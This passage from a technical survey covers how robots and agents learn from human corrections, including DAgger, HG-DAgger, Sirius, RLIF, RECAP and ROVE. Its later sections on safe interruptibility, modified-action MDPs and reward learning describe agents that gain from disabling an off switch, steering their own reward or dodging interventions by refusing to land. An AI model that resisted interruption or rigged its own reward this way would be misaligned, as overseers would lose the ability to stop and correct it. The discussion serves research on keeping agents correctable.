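| Without a preview, when an error happened or looked likely | 37% | 31% |
| With a preview, before the error | 40% | 54% |
| A mixture of the two | 52% | 12% |

Learning from preferences helped only when all the corrections came early. The largest gain was in towel folding, from 40% to 68%, while the lemon task gained only one more success in 25 attempts. With ordinary, later corrections, copying did slightly better. The most worrying result is that performance collapsed when the data mixed early and late corrections, because people supervising a robot at home will sometimes anticipate a mistake and sometimes react to one. Late corrections often begin by undoing an error, whereas early ones continue the task, so the two kinds of pair may have trained the policy toward conflicting behavior.

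The best result for copying, 52%, was also about as good as the best for preferences. Preferences look stronger in the paper's main comparison, at 70.3% against 44.0%, but that comparison used the previewed corrections for the preference method and the later ones for the copying method.

### Preferences alongside a reward for the task

If preferences alone don't show the robot what to do, a reward for finishing the task can supply the missing information. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, combine the two. The robot learns by trial and error from a reward of 1 for success. Whenever a person overrides it, the software stores the person's action $a_p$ and the rejected action $a_w$, then pulls the policy's current action $a$ towards the first and away from the second by minimising

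$$g(s)\big(\lVert a - a_p\rVert - \lVert a - a_w\rVert\big)$$

The *gate* $g(s)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how strong this pull is in state $s$. In states where people have intervened, the robot trains the gate towards $\sigma\big(Q(s,a_p) - Q(s,a)\big)$, where $Q$ is its estimate of future reward. The target is 0.62 if $Q$ is 0.5 higher for the person's action, 0.5 if the two actions are equal, and 0.38 if $Q$ is 0.5 higher for the robot's action. In other states, training pushes the gate towards zero, so the person's preferences have little influence in situations they never judged.

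| Task for a real robot arm | OHP-RL | Best of five competing methods |
|---|---|---|
| Press a bell from above | 100% | 100% |
| Push a ball | 70% | 46% |
| Move a sandbag | 68% | 66% |

OHP-RL's overall advantage over the best competitor is clear only for the ball. A further test with the sandbag is better evidence for reading corrections as preferences. The researchers changed the corrections so that they moved the arm away from danger but not towards the goal, which made them better than what the robot was doing but poor examples to copy. OHP-RL's success rate fell from 68% to 52%, while that of the closest competitor, which partly imitates the person, fell from 66% to 30%.

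OHP-RL needed both the task reward and the gate. On the bell task, it succeeded in 34% of attempts without the reward, and in 76% with the gate fixed at 0.5. Household robots often have no reliable signal of success, which would limit the method's use in homes.

### What each kind of feedback costs the person

All the experiments above turn corrections into preferences. A designer may instead have to choose between asking people for corrections and asking them to compare clips. A single correction usually carries more information than a single comparison. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to get past a rug. If a person prefers a route around the rug to one across it, the robot can rule out every reward function that favours going on the rug. A correction also rules out reward functions that favour getting the rug dirty, because the person could have pushed the robot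 onto a route that grazed the rug's edge but didn't.

The information in an answer is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of options, so a choice between two clips provides at most 1 bit and a choice among 64 distinguishable pushes at most 6. At four seconds per comparison, a typical speed for the raters in the 2017 experiments, a person can give up to 15 bits per minute. If the robot needs one correction per minute, the person gives up to 6 bits and spends the rest of the time watching. On these figures, corrections provide more information than comparisons only when the robot needs more than one every 24 seconds. The calculation leaves out what the robot can learn from the absence of a correction, and real answers contain less than the maximum, but it suggests that comparisons become the better choice as the robot makes fewer mistakes.

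Corrections also demand more sustained attention than preference comparisons. Someone comparing clips can take breaks, and Kaufmann and colleagues consider it essential for efficiency that the person need not be present continuously and that the agent need not wait for them. Correcting a robot, however, requires being there when it goes wrong. Previews like those in PPL and the headset study make mistakes easier to anticipate, but the person still has to watch the preview.

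Comparisons also take time because the person has to watch at least two clips before answering. Bıyık reports in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that letting people comment on a single clip in ordinary language, such as asking for larger slices of a dessert, was almost twice as fast. Choosing the most informative pairs of clips can reduce the number of questions. In Bıyık's research, this method needed a tenth as many questions as earlier ones.

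The clips people compare can show how an action turned out, whereas a person who interrupts the robot never finds out whether it would have recovered. In the shape-placing study, people corrected some movements that would have succeeded. If they had compared two finished attempts, they could have seen that both shapes were in their holes. But this requires letting the robot finish bad attempts, which is fine in a simulator but unsafe when the robot is, for example, at the top of a staircase.

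People can also give comparisons when they can't do the task themselves. Bıyık describes research in which users of a powered leg exoskeleton taught it how they liked to walk by giving preferences and ratings. Many such users could not have demonstrated the gait or pushed their own legs into it. A physical correction, by contrast, requires enough skill to improve on the robot's behavior as it happens.

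None of the experiments above gave people the same amount of time with each kind of feedback. Simulations by Jeon and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison. Their robot chose whichever form of feedback it expected to be most informative, which was demonstrations at first, then comparisons once it had a rough idea of the reward and needed to refine it. Corrections may also be most informative early, since people choose both corrections and demonstrations from a wide set of options, but these simulations don't establish that.

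An agent can also learn from corrections and preference comparisons together. According to *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022), earlier methods for learning from several kinds of feedback required either advance knowledge of the tasks the person might have in mind or reinforcement learning to find the best movement. Both are hard to arrange while a person is pushing the robot.

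When the robot does know the possible explanations for a correction, it can combine corrections with comparisons simply by multiplying the probabilities of the person's separate choices. After the push to 30 cm, the robot with the mug could show two clips, one at 30 cm and one at 10 cm, and ask which is better. If the person picks 30 cm, the robot's confidence that this is the ideal height rises from 87% to 98%. If the books had been in the way, and the push was therefore no evidence either way, the correct figure after the comparison would be 88%. The clips remove most of the doubt in both cases because both options are on the screen and the robot doesn't have to guess what else the person could have done.

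## Corrections compared with demonstrations

When a person takes over from a robot and steers it for a few seconds, the recording looks like a short demonstration. A robot can learn from either by *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy to predict the person's action in each recorded state. But a correction starts in a state the robot reached through its own actions, which helps address a well-known problem with cloning, where small errors can grow into large ones.

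### How small errors compound

Suppose the owner has steered the box-pushing robot around the rug many times, always through the same cells. The robot copies this route almost perfectly but once turns a cell too early. No demonstration passed through the cell it is now in, so its training data doesn't show how to get back. Its next move is partly a guess, and a wrong guess takes it further from anything the owner showed it. Researchers call this build-up of mistakes *compounding error*.

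Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound for the worst case. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the cloned policy makes a mistake in the states the expert visits, and let $T$ be the number of steps in the task. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and $J$ is the expected total cost. For a cloned policy $\pi$ and an expert $\pi^*$,

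$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The square appears because the policy has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps.

For example, suppose a robot makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps and never finds its way back. It spends an average of 4.9 steps off the route in a 100-step task and 18.8 in a 200-step task, almost four times as many. If it could recover from each mistake within one step, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

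### DAgger's loop

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which collects the expert's advice in the states that the learner reaches:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns to copy the recorded actions.
2. The current policy performs the task, and the software records the states it visits.
3. The expert labels each of these states with the action they would have taken there.
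4. The software adds the new labels to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the software keeps the policy that does best in a separate test.

If the robot turns too early in the second step, the owner labels the unfamiliar cell with the move that leads back to the route, and the next policy can learn that move. The expert can also take some of the actions in the second step, so that poor early policies don't fill the dataset with states a better policy will never visit. But Ross and colleagues report that letting the learner act alone after the first round often works best.

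With enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on the states from all $N$ rounds, and the $O(1)$ term does not grow with $T$. The important quantity is $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

Suppose a wrong turn adds two moves to the robot's route, so $u = 2$. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, DAgger's bound on the extra cost is 0.2 plus the constant, compared with 10 for cloning. If a wrong turn can send the robot down the stairs and end the delivery, $u$ can be as large as 100. DAgger's bound is then 10 plus the constant, which is no better than cloning's. The comparison also assumes the same error rate for both methods, although the learner visits more varied states than the expert, and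 the right actions in those states may be harder to learn.

### When copying demonstrations may be enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the gap between the two methods is smaller than these bounds suggest. The bound for cloning starts from an error rate per step and assumes the worst case after an error. Foster and colleagues instead examine the fraction of runs in which the policy departs from the expert at any point.

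The idea is easiest to see if the expert always takes the same action in a given state, and the robot has to find the expert's policy in a list of $|\Pi|$ candidates. A candidate that departs from the expert in a fraction $p$ of runs fits all $n$ demonstrations with probability $(1-p)^n$. With a million candidates and 1,000 demonstrations, there is at least a 95% chance that every candidate that still fits departs from the expert in at most

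$$\frac{\ln(1{,}000{,}000/0.05)}{1{,}000} = 1.7\%$$

of runs. Even if each departure ruined an entire 100-step run, the average cost would be 1.7 steps. The older argument would treat 1.7% as the error rate per step and multiply it by $T^2$, giving a bound of 168 steps, which is longer than the task.

To cover more general policies, Foster and colleagues analyse cloning with the *logarithmic loss*, $-\ln \pi(a \mid s)$, which is large when the policy gives the expert's action a low probability. They prove that the gap between the cloned policy's performance and the expert's then grows in proportion to $T\ln|\Pi|/n$. DAgger's bound is $uT\ln|\Pi|/n$, so DAgger has no advantage here even when mistakes are easy to undo. They also show that, without further assumptions about the policies, no method that consults the expert during training can improve on this kind of cloning in the worst case.

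Several assumptions decide whether the result applies:

| Assumption | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| The learner can represent the expert's policy exactly | The main guarantee no longer holds in this form |
| The policy uses the same rule at every step | $T^2$ can return, because each demonstration tests each step's rule only once |
| The expert always acts the same way in the same state | $T^2$ can be unavoidable, unless mistakes are easy to recover from |

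For a deployed robot, the first assumption is the most doubtful. If the owner steers around a rug that the robot's sensors don't detect, no number of demonstrations will let the robot represent the owner's policy. Foster and colleagues say that online advice probably helps in practice, in ways that existing theory is too coarse to explain. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the length-adjusted gap in score between cloned policies and the expert did not grow as the tasks got longer.

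### Taking over instead of labelling every state

DAgger's third step, labeling actions, is hard for people. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that someone who labels actions without controlling the car never feels the effect of their steering. If control switches back and forth at random, the car seems to respond late, and the person may start to overcorrect. The half-trained policy also drives some or all of the time, which is dangerous on a real road.

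In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), a person watches the policy drive, takes full control when the car gets into an unsafe situation, and hands control back once it is safe. The software records labels only while the person is driving, adds them to the training data and trains the next policy. This makes training safer and the labels better, but Kelly and colleagues warn that the method is unsuitable where people can't recognise danger and react quickly.

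HG-DAgger's drawback is that it labels fewer states than DAgger. If the person drives for 50 of 1,000 steps, HG-DAgger collects 50 labels, whereas DAgger would collect 1,000. HG-DAgger gets no labels for the states in which the person let the policy drive or, as in the blind-spot experiments, for the more dangerous states that the car would have reached without help.

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a two-lane road with stationary cars to steer around. All policies started from 10,000 labelled steps of demonstration. Each method then received up to 2,000 more labels in each of five rounds, and for cloning these came from further demonstrations. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two. The researchers also drove a real car among simulated obstacles:

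| Method | Collisions | Road departures |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

Cloning and DAgger each covered only about a kilometre in this test. Kelly and colleagues treat the results as a reason for further testing, not as proof.

The interventions also showed where the finished policy was likely to fail. The policy consisted of several neural networks, and the software recorded how much they disagreed at the moment of each takeover. It used the average from the latest takeovers as a threshold. Simulated drives that started in states with disagreement above the threshold had 12 times the collision rate of drives that started below it. So a car could use the threshold to decide when to hand over control, much as the blind-spot agent asked for help.

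### Sirius: weighting each part of a run

HG-DAgger discards everything the robot does by itself. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) introduced Sirius, which keeps most of this data but gives it less weight. A person monitors a deployed robot arm and takes over when necessary, while a new policy trains on the recordings from earlier rounds.

Sirius divides the recorded steps into four classes. If a class makes up a share $P(c)$ of the data and its target share is $P^*(c)$, each of its steps gets the weight

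$$w = \frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)}$$

The target for human interventions is one half. The target for the 15 robot actions before each intervention is zero, because the operator took about two seconds to react, and the robot was probably already going wrong. Demonstrations keep their original share, and the robot's other actions make up the rest. Here is an example with made-up shares:

| Class of data | Share of the data | Target share | Weight |
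|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 30% | 30% | 1 |
| Robot acting alone | 55% | 20% | 0.36 |
| Just before an intervention | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Human intervention | 10% | 50% | 5 |

One step of human control counts about 14 times as much as one step of ordinary robot control. Letting the robot continue counts as weak approval, except in the last two seconds before the person takes over.

In the journal version, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2024) explain that they keep the robot's own actions because doing so makes training more stable. Without them, the method would reduce to HG-DAgger, which had done worse in several earlier studies.

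Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks and two real ones. In one real task, the robot fitted two gears onto their shafts. In the other, it opened a drawer, put a coffee pod inside and closed the drawer. They compared Sirius with IWR, an earlier weighting method that does not separate demonstrations from the robot's own actions. They also trained an ordinary cloning method and a reinforcement learning method on Sirius's recordings.

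After three rounds, Sirius had the highest success rate without human help in all four tasks. It beat the best existing methods by 27% on the real robot and 8% in simulation. Ordinary cloning imitated all the data, including the robot's mistakes. The person always rescued the robot, so every recorded run ended in success, which made it hard for the reinforcement learning method to learn which states lead to failure.

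Each real-robot result comes from one training run and 32 attempts, and a single operator supervised each task. Still, simulation tests support the weighting scheme, because removing any class's special weight made the policy worse.

The researchers also tried limiting the robot's memory to 500 recordings, although one task had produced more than 3,000. Discarding the recordings with the fewest interventions worked at least as well as keeping everything and halved the training time, possibly because recordings with many interventions cover more varied states.

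### Learning to do better than the person

A policy that copies corrections also learns the faults of whoever made them. Suppose a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy cloned from that correction learns to brake hard at the last moment, when it should have avoided the situation. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) use this example in *RLIF* to argue that the timing of an intervention can be more informative than the action that follows.

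Their method gives the robot a reward of −1 for the step just before an intervention and 0 for every other step. Reinforcement learning then carries the penalty back to earlier actions. With a discount factor of 0.9, an action five steps before the penalised one has a value of $-0.9^5$, or −0.59, while an action that leads to no intervention has a value of 0. The method needs no other reward and doesn't assume that the person's action was good.

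Luo and colleagues compared RLIF with HG-DAgger on three simulated tasks, using programs of varying skill as the expert. In the table, a score of 100 means performance equal to that of a strong reference policy.

| Task and expert's own score | RLIF | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger | HG-DAgger, random interventions on 85% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen, 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 | 74 |
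| Turning a pen, 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 |
| Walking, 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 | 113 |
| Walking, 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 20 |
| Hopping, 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 | 87 |
| Hopping, 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 | 24 |

RLIF did far better than copying when the experts were weak. An expert that could hardly hop trained a robot that hopped very well. This was possible because the expert used a separate value function to decide when to step in, and this function could come from a much better policy than the one the expert used to act. If the estimated value of the expert's action exceeded that of the robot's by more than a set margin, the expert stepped in with a probability of about 95%. When the researchers made the value function less accurate, the robot learned less.

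Real people may not provide such a clear signal, since those in the Q-OIL study reacted mainly to stalled progress rather than to the robot's latest action. RLIF can cope with some delay because it carries the penalty back to earlier actions. It also worked with a human operator on a real arm. The arm fitted a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres on every attempt after six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes in total. It also unfolded a cloth in 95% of attempts after seven rounds.

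HIL-SERL, the method in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), adds a reward for finishing the task. It starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations and a classifier trained to recognise success from camera images. The robot then practises on its own, with a person taking over when needed, and earns a reward only when the classifier detects success. The tasks included flipping an object in a pan, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, and assembling a motherboard, a car dashboard and an IKEA shelf.

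Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, after which the robot almost always succeeded. Policies that imitated the same amount of human data had about half the success rate and took 1.8 times as long per attempt. Luo and colleagues also found corrections essential for the harder tasks, which the robot could hardly learn from scratch. But human data explains only part of HIL-SERL's advantage over imitation, since the robot also learned from its own practice and from the success signal.

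In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence applied a similar combination to a much larger model. π\*0.6 is a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It first trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots. It then learned each new task from further demonstrations, its own attempts and human corrections.

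The training method, RECAP, uses a value function that estimates how many steps remain until success. Suppose the estimate is 400 steps, and 50 steps later it is 300. The robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50, so the advantage of its actions is +50. If the later estimate were 380, the advantage would be −30. RECAP marks an action as good if its advantage exceeds a threshold and as bad otherwise. The policy trains on all the actions with the mark as an extra input, so bad attempts are still useful as examples of what not to do. When the robot is working, the software sets the mark to "good" so that the policy produces the kind of action that led to fast progress.

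On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the robot's completions per hour and roughly halved its failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption, and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. These tests were much longer than those in most studies of corrections. But corrections were an optional part of the training data, so they may account for only part of the improvement.

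### When the corrections themselves are poor

How well these methods work still depends on how they treat the human data. According to *ROVE* (2026), from researchers at XPENG Robotics and several universities, earlier methods such as HIL-SERL and RECAP typically treat interventions as good examples. This is a weak assumption for a humanoid robot, because the operator has to match the position of its whole body and both hands before taking over. Even skilled operators hesitate, pull a hand back or need time to adjust to the robot's position.

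ROVE divides each run into the robot's own attempt, the operator's adjustment and the recovery. Each step has a reward of −1, and the end of the adjustment adds a penalty of about 500. If the operator adjusts for 40 steps and then finishes in 200, the value is about −740 at takeover and −200 when the recovery begins. The penalty keeps hesitant movements during the adjustment from getting credit for the success that follows.

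The value function also has to learn from recoveries of very different quality. ROVE trains it with an *expectile loss*, which penalises an estimate $V$ for missing its target $\hat V$ by

$$\big|\tau - \mathbf{1}\{\hat V < V\}\big|\,(\hat V - V)^2$$

With $\tau = 0.5$, the result is an ordinary average. A higher $\tau$ penalizes underestimating a good outcome more than overestimating a bad one. Suppose half the recoveries from a state take 100 steps and the others take 300. The average value is −200, but with $\tau = 0.9$ the estimate is −120. The robot then compares each recovery with the better ones, so mediocre recoveries no longer count as progress.

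In tests on a real humanoid, ROVE's success rate rose over three rounds from 45.0% to 80.0% for wiping a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% for putting bread into a toaster. HG-DAgger did worse than a policy trained only on the original demonstrations, and the robot often moved hesitantly under it. So corrections can make a robot perform worse if it copies all of them.

### Using a correction in a different scene

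A copied correction also applies only in situations like the one where the person made it. If the owner moves the rug to another part of the room, having learned to go up in column 3, row 9 helps the robot little, but a rule such as "keep the box off the rug" would still apply.

Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIERECOVER*, try to extract such rules. The person takes over and also explains the correction in words, for example that the robot should keep a mug upright when placing it on a plate. A model that understands images and language then identifies the relevant objects and writes a short program for the cost of a possible movement:

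$$C = C_{\text{gate}}\,\big(C_{\text{correction}} + \lambda\, C_{\text{task}}\big)$$

The gate is 1 when the rule applies and 0 otherwise. The correction term measures how badly the movement breaks the rule, and the task term, with weight $\lambda$, keeps the robot from abandoning the task to obey the rule. The software checks the program against the recordings, and the model has to revise the program unless the cost of breaking the rule is higher before the person took over than while they were in control. During later runs, the robot's original policy, which never changes, proposes several movements, and the software picks the one with the lowest predicted cost.

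In three simulated kitchen tasks, OopsieRecover and a version of HG-DAgger received the same five to eight corrections per task. OopsieRecover improved both in the scenes where people had made the corrections and when the objects or the room changed, while HG-DAgger improved only in the original scenes. On three real tasks, OopsieRecover completed 61.0% of the stages on average, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. In a separate test of placing a mug in a coffee machine, it succeeded in 84% of attempts after eight corrections, while HG-DAgger reached 28% with at least as many.

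The comparison favours OopsieRecover because it also received the person's explanations. Its rules describe positions and movements, so they can't express that the robot is gripping an egg too hard. It also fails if none of the policy's proposed movements is good. But the results suggest that a few words about why a person stepped in can help more than many additional recordings of what they did.

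### Corrections or more demonstrations?

The better results for corrections could simply come from more human data. A fair test would give the same person equal time to demonstrate the task and to correct the robot. Several of the experiments nearly do this.

In Kelly and colleagues' driving test, HG-DAgger learned faster in simulation than cloning, even though cloning received as many new labels from demonstrations as HG-DAgger was due to receive from corrections. *RaC* (2025) made a similar comparison on three real tasks for a two-armed robot: hanging a shirt, sealing an airtight lid and packing a takeaway box. In RaC, people move the robot back to a state where it had been doing well, then show it how to continue. The resulting policies had higher success rates than policies trained on full demonstrations or on HG-DAgger-style corrections. They also needed less data and improved more with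 each additional batch.

The result from *ROVE* is less one-sided because additional demonstrations also improved the humanoid's performance. However, policies trained only on demonstrations rarely recovered from a failure. As in the 2018 games, the demonstrations probably contained few of the situations that follow a mistake.

Corrections can take more human time per label than demonstrations, because the person also has to watch while the agent acts. In the PPL driving experiment, a person watched 10,000 steps and was in control for 2,900 of them. In the same time, they could have recorded 10,000 steps of demonstrations. At that rate, collecting equal numbers of labels takes more than three times as long with corrections. Corrections therefore have to be more useful per label to match demonstrations for the same human time, unless someone would have had to watch the agent anyway.

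The time this takes is also a reason to begin with demonstrations, as HG-DAgger, Sirius and HIL-SERL all do. An untrained policy would need help almost constantly, and would mostly visit states that no longer matter once it has learned the task. After the demonstrations, corrections can cover what they missed, but corrections become scarcer as the robot improves. In the last round of Kelly and colleagues' experiment, HG-DAgger collected fewer labels than planned because the car needed too little help.

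## How interruptions affect a learning agent

A policy that copies corrections learns only from what the person did during an interruption. An agent that maximises reward can also learn from the reward it loses when interrupted. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or, for more reward, fetch boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot gets no reward on those trips, so it has an incentive to stay indoors, even though the person still wants the boxes fetched.

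### When the supervisor's action replaces the agent's

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, model interruptions with a *modified-action Markov decision process*. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, the agent always carries out the action its policy chooses. Langlois and Everitt add a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that action $a$ actually happens in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. This function can represent a supervisor's override, a rule that blocks certain actions or a damaged motor. *Discovering Agents* (2022) clarifies that the agent chooses its action without seeing the result of the modification.

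The effect on learning depends on the algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, they move this estimate towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}})$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the step, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $s'$ is the next state. Q-learning uses the best action available in $s'$, while Sarsa uses $a_{\text{next}}$, the action that actually happens there.

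Suppose the box-pushing robot reaches the edge of the rug after four moves. Going straight on takes another 8 moves, and turning back to go round takes another 16. If it had gone round from the start, the whole trip would have taken 16. The owner stops it at the edge three times out of four and sends it round. With no discounting, the two algorithms arrive at these estimates:

| Estimated reward | Q-learning | Sarsa |
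|---|---|---|
| From the edge of the rug | −8 | 0.75 × (−16) + 0.25 × (−8) = −14 |
| Heading for the rug | −12 | −18 |
| Going round from the start | −16 | −16 |

The Q-learning robot keeps heading for the rug, so the owner has to keep stopping it. The Sarsa robot goes around the rug, but only because the interruptions waste its time. If the owner stepped in just a quarter of the time, heading for the rug would be worth −14, and the Sarsa robot would start doing it again.

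An algorithm that ignores interruptions suits the warehouse, where rain doesn't make the boxes any less useful, but a robot using it learns nothing about the rug. The robot has to learn of the owner's objection in some other way, such as through the separate penalty that Saisubramanian and colleagues used.

Langlois and Everitt also tested a variant called Virtual Sarsa, which draws the next action in its update target from the agent's own policy, whatever the supervisor does. Like Q-learning, it converges to the policy that would be best without overrides. Virtual Sarsa learns the value of the policy it is following, so this result ruled out an earlier explanation that algorithms that do so adapt to overrides.

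One study compared four algorithms in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor might stop the agent unless it first disabled an off switch. In the other, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but most of its actions were then random.

| Algorithm | What it learns from | Leaves the off switch alone | Avoids the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best next action | Yes | No |
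| Virtual Sarsa | A next action from its own policy | Yes | No |
| Ordinary Sarsa | The next action that happens | No | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | The total reward of whole policies | No | Yes |

An algorithm that ignores overrides also ignores damage to its own ability to act. Designers can get the right behaviour in both the whisky and off-switch tests by treating the whisky's effect as part of the environment, but they must know in advance which changes the agent should take into account. The results for Virtual Sarsa are less clear than they appear in the table, because some runs switched back and forth between strategies in the off-switch test. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to the fixed learning rate.

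### What safe interruptibility guarantees

Orseau and Armstrong had already proved a version of this result for interruptions. They describe an interrupted agent as a mixture of two policies:

$$\pi_{\text{int}}(a \mid s) = \theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \big(1-\theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

$I(s)$ indicates whether the agent should be interrupted, for example because someone has pressed a stop button. $\theta_t$ is the probability that the interruption then takes effect at time $t$, and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is what the agent does while interrupted, such as standing still.

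A policy is *safely interruptible* if, whatever $I$ and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ are, $\theta_t$ can rise to 1 in such a way that

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big(V^*_t - V^\pi_t\big) = 0$$

with probability 1. $V^*_t$ and $V^\pi_t$ are the values of the best policy and of the agent's own policy from the current point on, if nobody interrupts again. In other words, the agent eventually acts as well as if it had never been interrupted and never would be.

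Q-learning is safely interruptible because its target doesn't depend on what happens during an interruption, but Sarsa is not. In Orseau and Armstrong's two-state counterexample, the best policy is worth 2 without interruptions but less than 1.75 with frequent ones, so Sarsa learns an alternative worth 1.8. Drawing the next action from the agent's own policy makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

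The proofs assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, so they don't cover a robot that falls down the stairs and breaks. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often while its rate of random exploration falls to zero. If the owner stopped the robot at the rug every time, it could never learn what crossing the rug is worth.

For this reason, $\theta_t$ has to stay below 1 during learning, so the agent sometimes ignores the stop button. One schedule that meets the proof's conditions is $\theta_t = 1 - 1/\ln t$. After a million steps, the agent would still ignore about 7% of attempts to interrupt it. Another schedule depends on how often the agent has visited a state and lowers the figure to 1% after 10,000 visits, which is still hard to accept for a machine that can hurt someone.

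### Interruptions during policy-gradient training

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the result extends to methods that adjust the policy directly. Langlois and Everitt found that REINFORCE, a basic method of this kind, behaved differently from their four other algorithms, but did not work out why. The question matters because many robots and language models train with *policy gradients*, which make actions more likely if they turn out better than expected.

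When a supervisor takes over completely, the agent's proposed action is never carried out, so there is no result to judge it by. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) shows that these steps contribute nothing to the policy gradient. The policy can therefore remain unreliable in the states where supervisors most often step in.

In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) trained simulated drones and deliberately left the steps flown by a supervisor out of the policy update. A second network, which estimates future reward, still learned from those steps. The drones also had a memory of recent observations, which continued to update during each override. After the supervisor handed back control, this altered memory led to worse decisions and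 more collisions. An ordinary network with memory had this problem even after training with the same kinds of interruptions. Giving the network a signal that an override was under way, and processing that signal separately, reduced collisions after interruptions by 74% in the best design.

Too much intervention can also make the data less useful. In *MInTRL* (2026), a judge could continue a language model's partly written answers during training. Performance improved most when the judge wrote about 2 to 4% of the text. When the judge wrote much more, the model did worse than with no intervention, probably because it was learning from text too unlike its own.

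### Penalising the interruption itself

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows that penalising interruptions, as RLIF does, works only if the interruptions reveal enough about the task. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, only the best policy avoids all interruptions. But if the supervisor objects to just one action in one state, a huge number of policies avoid all interruptions, and many of those policies are useless.

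In one demonstration, an agent had to land a simulated spacecraft, and a supervising program interrupted it whenever it descended too fast near the ground. The agent trained with RLIF learned to avoid interruptions by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

Their alternative, RIFT, starts from a policy $\pi_0$ that already has some idea of the task, and looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

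$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big]\Big)\right]$$

where $\phi$ is the probability of an interruption and $\omega$ controls how closely the agent sticks to its original policy. RIFT learned to land, and it also coped better with delayed interruptions. But it needs a useful starting policy. When Pronovost and colleagues started it from one that had learned only from interruptions, its success rate stayed at about 50%. All of the supervisors were simulated.

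### Learning a reward while acting on it

So far, the reward for the task has stayed the same. A different problem arises when the agent is still learning what to value, because its actions may affect what it is taught. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and will adopt whichever answer it gets. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it does better by asking its mother, and so its choice of whom to ask determines its goal.

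Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions that limit this. Let $h$ be the complete history of the agent's actions and observations, and $P(R \mid h)$ the probability that the agent ends up with reward function $R$ after that history. The learning process is *unriggable* if the average reward function it produces,

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\,R$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, whatever has happened so far. The stricter condition is that the process is *uninfluenceable*, which means that the right reward depends only on facts about the environment $\mu$, and the agent's actions affect only how much it finds out about them:

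$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

| What the child expects its parents to say | Unriggable | Uninfluenceable |
|---|---|---|
| They will agree, but on either career | Yes | Yes |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Yes | No |
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | No | No |

In the middle row, the child can't push the average answer towards banking, but if the parents disagree, which parent it asks still determines its career.

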